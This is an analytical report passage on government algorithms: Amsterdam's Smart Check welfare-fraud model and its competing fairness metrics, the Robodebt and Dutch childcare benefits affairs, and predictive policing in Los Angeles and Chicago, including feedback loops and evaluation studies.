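Some Australian officials knew averaging was legally doubtful before Robodebt began, yet the scheme ran for more than four years. The Dutch practice lasted longer. Compensation covers benefits going back to 2005, and more than two years passed between the Ombudsman's report and the Council of State's change of position. Routine audits did not stop the practice in either country. People inside both governments had found the problem, so the delay came mostly from others refusing to act on it.

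The burden of proof explains much of the difference in how the two affairs ended. Australian law required the government to show that a debt existed. Robodebt reversed that in practice, so the government was likely to lose if a court examined the scheme closely, and it protected the scheme by keeping test cases out of court. Dutch parents had a legal duty to prove their costs, and the highest court agreed with the tax office about the consequences of failing, so parents could get their cases heard but kept losing. Going to court therefore ended Robodebt fairly quickly once Amato's case was under way, whereas Dutch parents also needed journalists and members of parliament to change public opinion of them.

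Some Dutch parents again have to prove their case to be compensated. Those who accept standard amounts for further damage face a lighter test, but parents with larger losses can ask for an individual calculation. They must then make a plausible case that the benefit debt caused the loss, and show how large it was. Some requirement like this is hard to avoid if the state is to pay for a failed business or a lost house. But many of these events happened ten or more years ago, and parents who lost their house may no longer have the papers they need.

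Refunds worked best for Australians who had paid a modest false debt and suffered little else, because they got their money back with interest. The Dutch minimum of €30,000 is much more generous, and for a parent with a small debt it may exceed the loss. For others, neither approach comes close to covering the loss. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck, victims of the Dutch affair whose two daughters, now 12 and 13, had only recently come home from foster care. The Dutch government had promised to re-examine the files of all affected families whose children had been taken into care, to check whether the decisions were right, but in September 2026 it said it would not do so for now.

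## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

In 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits affair became a national scandal, Amsterdam began designing a new way to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Officials wanted to show that a city could use machine learning for such checks without discriminating. They consulted academics and the firm Deloitte, tested their model for bias, corrected it and tested it again, but the city wasn't willing to keep the resulting system.

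Caseworkers in Amsterdam already read every welfare application and pass the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. These investigations can delay payments, and more than half find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Officials hoped a new model, Smart Check, would replace the caseworkers' initial review and refer fewer people for investigation, and do so more accurately. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

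### How Smart Check scored an application

The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) writes that leaving out protected characteristics is broadly enough to avoid direct discrimination. But leaving them out doesn't rule out indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough reason.

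Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a number for each feature and adds the numbers up. In an invented example, the model starts at −0.2, adds 0.4 because a woman has had benefits before, subtracts 0.1 for her assets and adds 0.5 because she has several addresses. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), converts the total of 0.6 into a risk score of 0.65. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so she would be investigated. If her addresses had added nothing, she would have scored 0.52 and would not have been flagged.

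An official can therefore see which feature made the difference. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) point out in *Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* that the model is still partly a black box because complex statistics produce the number for each feature, and that an applicant who wants to challenge the 0.5 for her addresses would have to dispute those statistics. They add that the city never made clear why it hadn't considered plain rules, which are easier to explain.

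The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases had the label "worth investigating", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the method paper by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the model. Most of the people in the training data were already under suspicion, so a model that learns from them will give ordinary applicants scores that are too high.

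If half of the training cases and 7% of ordinary applications are worth investigating, a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that a training case deserves an investigation. The odds for ordinary applications are about 13 times lower, so an application with that score has only about a 9% chance of deserving an investigation. Flagging it makes sense only if a needless investigation is less than about a tenth as bad as missing a faulty application. This estimate is rough because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and they made mistakes too.

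The city admitted that the labels were also subjective. If caseworkers had been too quick to label foreign applicants' files as worth investigating, the model would have learned to do the same. A test that relied on the same labels would then have counted some of the model's mistakes as correct.

### Four measures of fairness

A false positive here is an application that the model flagged but a human reviewer judged not worth investigating. The counts below are calculated from percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for the first version of the model, scaled to 1,000 applicants in each group.

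| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and worth investigating (TP) | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged but not worth investigating (FP) | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged but worth investigating (FN) | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged and not worth investigating (TN) | 393 | 226 |

These four counts are enough to calculate four common measures of fairness. A model is fair by a given measure if that measure is the same for both groups.

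| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged share of the whole group (false positive share) | FP / whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The false positive rate is the chance that the model flags someone whose application has nothing wrong with it. This rate was much higher for non-Dutch applicants. The model also flagged a larger share of all non-Dutch applicants, and wrongly flagged a larger share. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so anyone who looked only at this measure, the false discovery rate, would conclude that the model was biased against the Dutch.

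### Why the measures conflict

The underlying rates differed. In these data, 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. (Both rates are so far above 7% that the figures probably come from cases like those in the training data.)

Suppose a better model wrongly flagged 137 people per 1,000 in both groups, which would make the wrongly flagged share equal. Among the Dutch, those 137 would come from 530 people with nothing to investigate, a false positive rate of 26%. Among the non-Dutch they would come from only 403, a rate of 34%. In general, if *p* is the share of a group that is worth investigating:

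wrongly flagged share = false positive rate × (1 − *p*)

If *p* differs between two groups, they can't be equal on both measures unless the model never wrongly flags anyone.

To give non-Dutch applicants the same false positive rate and the same share of wrong flags as Dutch applicants, the model could flag only 263 per 1,000 of them, compared with 346 per 1,000 Dutch applicants. It would flag non-Dutch applicants less often even though more of their applications were worth investigating, and it would miss nearly three quarters of the non-Dutch applications that were.

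A model as uneven as this one can improve on several measures of fairness at once, although it can't make the groups equal on all of them. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-off by comparing it to whack-a-mole, where reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 non-Dutch applicants instead of 177 and nothing else had changed, the gap between the groups would have narrowed on three of the four measures. It would have widened only for the share of flags that were wrong, from about 6 percentage points to 12.

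Amsterdam chose to equalise the wrongly flagged share because it saw needless investigations as a burden and wanted each group to bear the same amount per head. It rejected the share of wrong flags because it thought that measure was about the efficiency of the predictions, not the harm to vulnerable groups. Under the city's choice, honest applicants of different nationalities can still face different risks of being flagged, as the 26% and 34% in the example show. Someone who cared most about making those risks equal would equalise the false positive rate. There is also a case for equalising the share flagged, because according to Weerts, selecting a person for a check legally counts as a disadvantage even if no penalty follows.

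The city's measure has the practical advantage that calculating it requires checking only the people the model flags. The false positive rate also depends on how many unflagged applications were in order, and nobody investigates those. Weerts writes that, without further assumptions, such error rates can't be reliably estimated from people already under investigation. Investigating a random sample of all applicants would solve this, but the data specialists she interviewed said that inspectors see little point in checking people whose applications are almost certainly in order. The sample must also be large where problems are rare. If 7% of applications deserve investigation, a random sample of 500 would include only about 35 of them.

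### A trial without consequences, and a correction

The city first tested the model in May 2022, on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, but their findings had no consequences for the applicants. The test revealed serious bias. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

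The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted, a technique called reweighting. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 cases in each group:

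| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 40 cases, weight 1.25 | 60 cases, weight 0.83 |
| Not worth investigating | 60 cases, weight 0.83 | 40 cases, weight 1.25 |

With these weights, each cell counts as 50 cases, so nationality no longer predicts the label. The model therefore gains much less from using features that correlate with nationality.

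Whether this makes the model more accurate depends on why the labels differed. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of non-Western applicants, the weights remove some of the caseworkers' error. But if those applicants did submit more faulty applications, perhaps because the forms were not in their first language, the weights make the model worse at finding faults but spread the burden more evenly. Weerts explains that the data alone can't show which is true.

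Reweighting made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, as the city wanted, though the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged than people without children, and the correction widened that gap. The city didn't notice because it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

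Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that even a successful correction for nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Such biases would be hard to detect because dividing applicants more finely leaves fewer people in each group.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real incoming applications, though the city's own pages date the start to April. This time, a flag could lead to an investigation. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, describes three human steps after a flag: one official checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

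The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model was also supposed to reduce investigations, but it increased them, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. One reason for the disagreement may be the lack of a good comparison. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so any comparison had to use their results from another period. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application at the same time, which would have allowed a direct comparison,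 but neither account gives one. Lighthouse Reports' version is the more credible of the two, because it published its figures and methods.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The project team had wanted to test the model for about another year, although its manager, Paul de Koning, accepted that the city could not say definitely that the model wasn't discriminating. The city council agreed to end the project in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally and selects cases better than staff do.

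### Threshold, data shift or chance

Investigations probably rose because the threshold was too low. Lighthouse Reports found that the ratio of false positives to false negatives was much higher in the pilot than before, as one would expect if scores based on heavily suspected people were applied to ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

A higher threshold might not have removed the reversed bias. It would have reduced false positives in every group, but the size of each reduction depends on how that group's scores were distributed, which the published totals don't show.

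The applicants may also have changed. The city had checked its correction on existing cases, and the weights suited the pattern of labels in them. If the people who applied in the summer of 2023 had different housing or income histories, a correction that was right for the old data could have been too large for the new data. This would explain why the bias reversed rather than returned, but nobody has tested this explanation.

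Chance is also a serious possibility. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, so that women were wrongly flagged 22% more often. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in 13 even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex. If wrongful flags were rarer, chance would produce a 22% gap more often. Testing several characteristics also makes it more likely that at least one will show a gap by chance. Lighthouse Reports' method paper includes no significance tests, and some of the specialists Weerts interviewed wanted guidance on dealing with small datasets and many comparisons.

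So the pilot is reasonable evidence that the correction couldn't be relied on, but weak evidence that the model had a lasting bias against women or Dutch people. A second trial could have tested the reweighted model on new applications without consequences for applicants, running for longer and collecting more cases. Experts who only reread a file would have learned less than investigators who can question the applicant. But nobody would have faced an investigation because of a model whose correction had not yet been tried on new people.

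### An audit on the city's own computers

Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw could examine all this because Amsterdam was unusually open. Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, and the city handed them over immediately. In Rotterdam, where reporters had investigated an earlier welfare model, officials released key information only by accident, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023).

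The journalists could not tell from the model alone how real applicants had fared, and European privacy law prevented the city from sharing their records. So the journalists wrote tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement like this. The totals covered eight characteristics, such as gender, age under 30 and Dutch citizenship. They were calculated for the training data, the trial without consequences and the live pilot, for the model before and after reweighting. Amnesty International had no comparable access in Telangana, where it couldn't afford the software it wanted to test.

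The method has clear limits:

- The journalists had to trust the city, which could have altered the numbers. They saw no sign that it had, and the results largely agreed with its internal reports.
- The city could not reproduce all of its own work. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test cases, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from its published bias report by more than rounding, though the conclusions were much the same.
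- Totals for women and totals for non-Dutch people can't be combined into a result for non-Dutch women, so the audit could not check de Zwart's main objection.
- In a comparison by citizenship, a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco counts as Dutch, so bias against people like her would not show up.

An independent body could run the tests instead of the city. Weerts suggests that Statistics Netherlands, which has legal powers to use sensitive data for research, could help government bodies test for discrimination under strict conditions. This would reduce the need to trust the city and might allow tests by migration background.

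### What recipients' representatives wanted

The city's Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, opposed the project from early on. Officials presented the model to the council in late 2021. In March 2022, two months before the first test, the council called for the project to end. It objected to the use of year of birth, the lack of democratic control and the processing of so much personal data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

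The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group. But the council had good reason to ask whether scoring everybody was proportionate. At a fraud rate of 3%, the pilot's 1,600 applications would have included only about 48 fraudulent ones. Officials could fairly reply that they were also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if nobody catches them early.

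Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member who helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, said everyone on the council had distrusted the plan. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with its distrust of recipients, the endless paperwork, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association worried that officials would hide behind "digital walls", making mistakes harder to correct.

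The elected city council had little say before the pilot. It heard about the project only in March 2023, after years of work. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. She thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified at all.

The Participation Council no longer exists. The city executive proposed abolishing it in December 2023, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), and former members can't join the advisory council covered by the rules in Gemeente Amsterdam (2025). There is no evidence that either decision was related to Smart Check.

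### Did the safeguards work?

The pilot's defenders can say that the city tested a risky system, found that it didn't work and stopped it within months, whereas the childcare benefits affair lasted for years. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, argues that finding a good solution requires trial and error. But the test results alone didn't end the project, since the team still wanted to continue after seeing them. It ended because Groot Wassink, an elected politician, would have had to defend the model in public, which he later said he would have found very difficult.

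De Zwart thinks the city should never have started the project. He considers it wrong to judge people by predictions based on other people's past behaviour, and says the city used every tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He would rather have an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Amnesty International also opposes using AI for such decisions.

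This objection is strong against adding a new layer of suspicion, but it also applies to the old system, since caseworkers too judge applicants by what they have seen before. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that by stopping the model, the city chose to return to a process with its own biases. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the council had always said so. Her position is consistent, because she wanted less suspicion of applicants whether officials or software did the checking.

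Meuwese and colleagues, who all have roles at the non-profit Algorithm Audit, take a middle position. They cite its Rotterdam advice, which accepts risk scoring of welfare recipients under strict conditions and recommends using it alongside manual selection and random samples. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that Rotterdam could have found its model's bias before launch by examining the categories it used, which included language courses and details of family life. Amsterdam did much of that and removed the obvious problems, yet its first model still wrongly flagged non-Western applicants at almost twice the rate of Western ones, so a model's results need testing even after a worthwhile review of its categories.

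If Lighthouse Reports is right about the pilot, even someone who accepts risk scoring in principle should agree that Amsterdam was right to stop it. The model sent more people to investigators without being noticeably better at choosing them, so it offered no benefit to justify the risk of discrimination. The failure of one model with a badly set threshold doesn't prove that every such model would fail. But Bodaar, who had supported the project, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

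Caseworkers again choose whom to investigate. The city promised a report on human bias in that process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

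## Predictive policing in Los Angeles, Chicago and elsewhere

Amsterdam's model picked out welfare applications for investigation. Police forces have used software in a similar way to choose which streets to patrol and which people to watch. They use scores for places to send officers to particular blocks, where the officers may question anyone who happens to be there. A person's score stays linked to their name, and prosecutors in Chicago could see these scores.

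### How PredPol scored places

The best-known software for scoring places came from PredPol, an American company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Its model comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. Burglary follows a similar pattern, because burglars often go back to a street where they have succeeded.

The software divides a city into squares 150 metres wide and calculates an expected crime rate for each:

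λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the square's base rate, which doesn't change from day to day. The sum covers every earlier crime in the square, and *tᵢ* is the time of each one. Each crime raises the rate by θω at first, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω.

Suppose a square has a base rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or one every 50 days, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1. A burglary adds 0.02 to the expected rate, doubling it. This increase halves about once a week and is almost gone after a month. Over time it adds up to θ, so each crime leads to an average of 0.2 further crimes.

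Every day the software fits these numbers to the past year's records and lists the 20 highest-scoring squares for the next shift. It uses the type, time and place of each crime, but no information about the people who live there. This is a fairly simple form of machine learning, and an outsider with the crime records can rebuild it.

### The trial in Los Angeles and Kent

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested the model in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and two divisions of the Kent police in England. Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its board of advisers. The remaining two worked for the police forces that hosted the trial.

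They first compared the software's predictions with those of a police crime analyst, while officers were not acting on either. Each set covered 20 squares per 12-hour shift. The last column below, calculated from the number of squares, is an upper limit because two crimes can fall in the same square.

| Division | Crimes that fell in the software's squares | Crimes that fell in the analyst's squares | Software squares that had a crime |
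|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software beat the analysts in all three places. Its squares covered only 0.11% of Maidstone at any one time but contained 9.8% of the crime there, which is impressive. Even so, the chance of a crime happening in a given square during a shift was less than 3%.

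In the second test, a random draw each day decided whether officers in a Los Angeles division got the software's map or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using the software's map reduced crime by 7.4%.

That figure compares average patrolling of the software's squares with no patrolling of them, not the software with the analysts. The estimate for the analysts' squares was a 3.5% reduction, which was not statistically significant. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler acknowledge in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the data are too imprecise to show that the software did better.

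The 7.4% figure has a further problem. The draw determined which map officers got, but the time they spent in the squares depended on how much free time they had. Officers have more free time on quiet days, so extra patrols could coincide with less crime even if they prevented none.

Comparing software days directly with analyst days avoids this problem and shows almost no difference in crime. Foothill division had 346 crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day on software days and 8.9 on analyst days. A trial of this size could easily miss a benefit as small as the one the authors estimated, so these figures don't prove that the software was useless. The trial is good evidence that the software predicted crime better than these analysts did, but weak evidence that it prevented more crime.

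The software's map also changed very little. In Southwest division, 97% of its squares were the same the next day and 62% were the same a month later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. Much of its advantage may have come from using a full year of records, while the Los Angeles analysts mostly looked at the past week. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such models beat long-term crime maps, but this trial did not include one. For people who lived in those squares, the stable map meant police had a reason to return to the same block for months.

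### Shreveport, Philadelphia and Plainfield

*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood for the non-profit research organisation RAND, examines a different model in Louisiana. Over seven months in 2012, three police districts used statistical predictions of property crime and three similar ones used ordinary hot-spot maps. Property crime did not fall in the districts using predictions compared with the others. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) suggests that the idea may not work, that the trial may have been too small, or that some districts may not have followed the programme, but six districts are too few to tell which explanation is right.

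Philadelphia ran a larger experiment with software called HunchLab, randomly assigning 20 police districts to four groups. In the first group, officers were told which squares were at risk. The second group sent a marked car to those squares, the third sent an unmarked car, and the fourth carried on as usual. Property crime fell by 31% in the squares with marked cars, but the result was not statistically significant. The fall amounted to about three crimes in three months in an average district, because squares this small have very little crime. Neither of the other methods made a meaningful difference.

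The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, published the sharpest criticism of PredPol's accuracy in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). Its reporters obtained 23,760 predictions made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, between February and December 2018. They removed 129 predictions where a police car had been at the predicted location, in case its presence had deterred a crime, and checked the rest against crime reports. Fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type during the shift. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

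The 0.5% is not comparable with the 4.7% from Los Angeles, because it is the share of predictions that came true, while the 4.7% is the share of crimes that fell in a square. The comparable figure for Southwest Los Angeles is about 1%, in a trial that PredPol's founders presented as a success. Plainfield's software also produced about 80 predictions a day, but the city never had more than 22 reported crimes of all types in one day, so only about a quarter of the predictions could have come true even on the worst day. The Markup's test shows that most predictions did not come true, but it can't show whether an analyst would have done better.

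Whether a hit rate of 1% is good enough depends on what officers do when they arrive. By the reasoning this report applied to benefit flags, a visit is worthwhile at that rate only if a needless visit is less than a ninety-ninth as bad as a missed crime. That may be true if officers only drive past, but it is much harder to defend if they stop and search people. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup that "if you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there." The Markup also cites a study in which Black and Latino boys whom police had stopped suffered more emotional distress and later committed more offences.

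Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of the software and $15,500 for an extension. Captain David Guarino said the department hardly used it, if at all, and could have put the money towards a summer mentoring scheme.

### How a feedback loop works

Police learn little about crime on streets they don't patrol, just as a welfare office learns little about applications it doesn't investigate. When police patrol the places where a system predicts crime, the crime they record there can therefore appear to confirm the prediction.

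Suppose districts A and B are equally risky, but past patrols happened to record 10 crimes in A and 5 in B. The police have one car. Each day they choose a district at random, in proportion to the crimes on record, so the car goes to A two days out of three. Officers find a crime on every second day of patrol, wherever they are, and nobody records anything in the other district. These are the average results after 300 days:

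| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes on record at the start | 10 | 5 |
| Days with a patrol | 200 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 100 | 50 |
| Crimes on record at the end | 110 | 55 |

The records still show twice as much crime in A, and the police now have 165 records supporting the mistake instead of 15.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that more data will not correct this. Luck in the early days shifts the split, which then settles at a level unrelated to the real crime rates. Starting from 10 and 5, B would end up with the larger share about one time in eleven. The loop is worse if the districts differ slightly. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, the police eventually send the car to the second district every day. And if they always choose the district with more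 crimes on record, as a list of top-scoring squares encourages them to, they never visit B again.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had shown a loop like this in 2016 by simulating PredPol's algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. The simulated software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac also compared police records with estimates of drug use based on health surveys. In their data, which Ensign and colleagues reused, one area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first.

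The simulation is convincing about drug crime, which police mostly find by looking for it. It is weaker evidence about the Los Angeles programme, which predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, because victims usually report those crimes.

### What weakens the loop

The public reports crimes whether or not a patrol car is nearby. If people in A and B report crimes at the same rate, the split between the two gradually returns to half and half. In the example of the 10% and 11% districts, the riskier one has 52.4% of the crime. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, it would get 100% of the patrols if only discovered crimes counted, but 53.6% if reported and discovered crimes counted equally, so the loop would remain but have little effect.

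That result depends on people everywhere being equally willing to call the police. Fewer than half of violent and property crimes in the United States were reported to the police in 2022, according to The Markup, and an earlier federal report found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report a crime than white and richer ones. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which districts with low reporting got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their real crime rate. Using reported crime therefore replaces one distortion with another. A neighbourhood that distrusts the police may get too little protection, and one that calls often may get more patrols than its crime rate justifies.

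Ensign and colleagues also suggest correcting the data by discarding more of the records from places that police visit more. In the example, the car spends two thirds of its days in A, so the police keep one third of the crimes they find there, or about 33 of the 100, and two thirds of those they find in B, or about 33 of the 50. The remaining records correctly show equal crime in both places. This works with any software because it changes only the input data. But the police would have to log which crimes their own patrols discovered, and no correction of this kind can restore a crime that nobody reported.

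PredPol's founders answered the charge of racial bias with arrest data from the Los Angeles trial. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when the software chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. Total arrests in each division did not rise. Inside the predicted squares, arrests roughly doubled, but so did recorded crime, and the number of arrests per crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in the third. Brantingham and Mohler were directors of PredPol when they published this.

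The finding is useful but narrow. It compares the software with human analysts, so it would show no difference if both sent officers to the wrong places. The study had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest, which are far more common than arrests. It also could not have detected a feedback loop developing over years, because software days and analyst days alternated at random and drew on the same crime records. Any distortion that built up on software days would have affected the analysts' maps too. The paper says that pessimism may be warranted if police apply the method to drug offences or arrests. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), on a field experiment in Pittsburgh, gives a similar warning about drug arrests.

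In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo found that PredPol's predictions in 38 places fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. According to a press investigation copied in the AI Incident Database, a 2018 study of Indianapolis led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that Latino residents would have faced two to four times as much patrolling as white residents if the city had used the software. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate.

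Stopping the software doesn't remove the problem, because police then go back to older ways of choosing hot spots. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback loops with both predictive software and traditional hot-spot maps. The software was more accurate and less biased on average over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some runs, the extra police went to white neighbourhoods. The direction of the bias depends on the city and its records, so results from Oakland may not apply to other cities.

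### Chicago's list of people

In 2012, Chicago's police began using the Strategic Subject List, which scored people on how likely they were to be involved in a shooting, as victim or shooter. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models, and federal grants funded the work with $3.8 million.

Saunders and colleagues at RAND evaluated Chicago's 2013 pilot, which listed the 426 people the model rated at highest risk. That version relied on networks of people who had been arrested together. Commanders received the names and decided for themselves what to do. The researchers compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved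 cases.

Matching is weaker than random assignment because the people on the list may have differed from their matches in ways that the data did not record. The pilot also had little chance of showing a benefit. Saunders and colleagues note that even a person at "very high risk" might have a 1% chance of involvement in a homicide in a year. Among 426 people, that is about four cases, so halving the risk would prevent about two in a city with more than 400 homicides a year.

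The police expanded the programme anyway. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Each calculation included everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor driving offence. Although the programme was meant to find future victims, it left out some of the people most obviously at risk, those who had been shot but never arrested, because the police had no identification number for victims.

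The fifth version of the model, the last to use the name, scored people on:

- their age at their latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher
- how often someone had shot them, or seriously assaulted them
- arrests for violence, weapons and drugs
- whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling
- whether police had recorded them as gang members

An arrest counted toward a person's score even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person. This creates a feedback loop for people much like the one for places: an arrest raises the score, which attracts police attention, which makes another arrest more likely. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) examined 13 places that had used or developed predictive policing while under official investigation or court supervision for unlawful policing. They cite Chicago as a case where data from such policing went straight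 into the system.

Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who had stayed out of trouble for two years kept his old score. One district commander thought about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the police's own figure was 16.3%.

It was never clear whether a high score should lead to help or punishment. The police used scores to refer people to social services, but also as a possible reason for tougher prosecution. Someone officially warned because of a score could face harsher charges at their next arrest, even if they had no convictions. Every officer could look up the scores, and from 2015 they appeared in arrest reports. The county sheriff also had access, although police technology staff told the Inspector General that no outside agency did. The police sometimes sent scores to prosecutors and the mayor's office.

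By the time RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the police were already using the fifth. Neither RAND nor the police evaluated versions two to five.

### How the American programmes ended

Chicago's police told the Inspector General in August 2019 that they would close the programme, and did so on 1 November. The Inspector General's advisory came out the following January. The review may have hastened the decision, but federal funding also ran out in September 2019, and the police had made no plan to replace it. They had no copy of the algorithm, which the university still held. The Inspector General's clearest contribution was to explain publicly what had gone wrong and to ask the police to delete the scores from their databases.

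Los Angeles had its own programme for scoring people, LASER, which gave points for factors such as gang membership and violent arrests. Local activists campaigned against it and sued for records. In March 2019 the police department's inspector general reported that officers had applied the criteria inconsistently, and that the available data could not show whether PredPol reduced crime. The department dropped LASER within weeks and PredPol in the spring of 2020. The police chief blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget, while *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* links the decision to years of local resistance and national criticism. Both explanations are plausible, since a department short of money is likely to cut a disputed programme with no proven benefit.

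Some city councils went further and banned predictive policing. Santa Cruz, California, did so in June 2020, and Oakland's council followed with a unanimous vote in January 2021. These bans bind later police chiefs, whereas Chicago and Los Angeles could resume predictive policing at any time.

Criminal courts had almost no part in this. When asked, none of the police forces in The Markup's earlier investigation could name an arrest that had come directly from a PredPol prediction. National associations of defence lawyers and prosecutors could not recall a trial that involved such an arrest. An officer who stops somebody in a predicted square will normally give another reason, so the person can't know that software was involved or challenge it.

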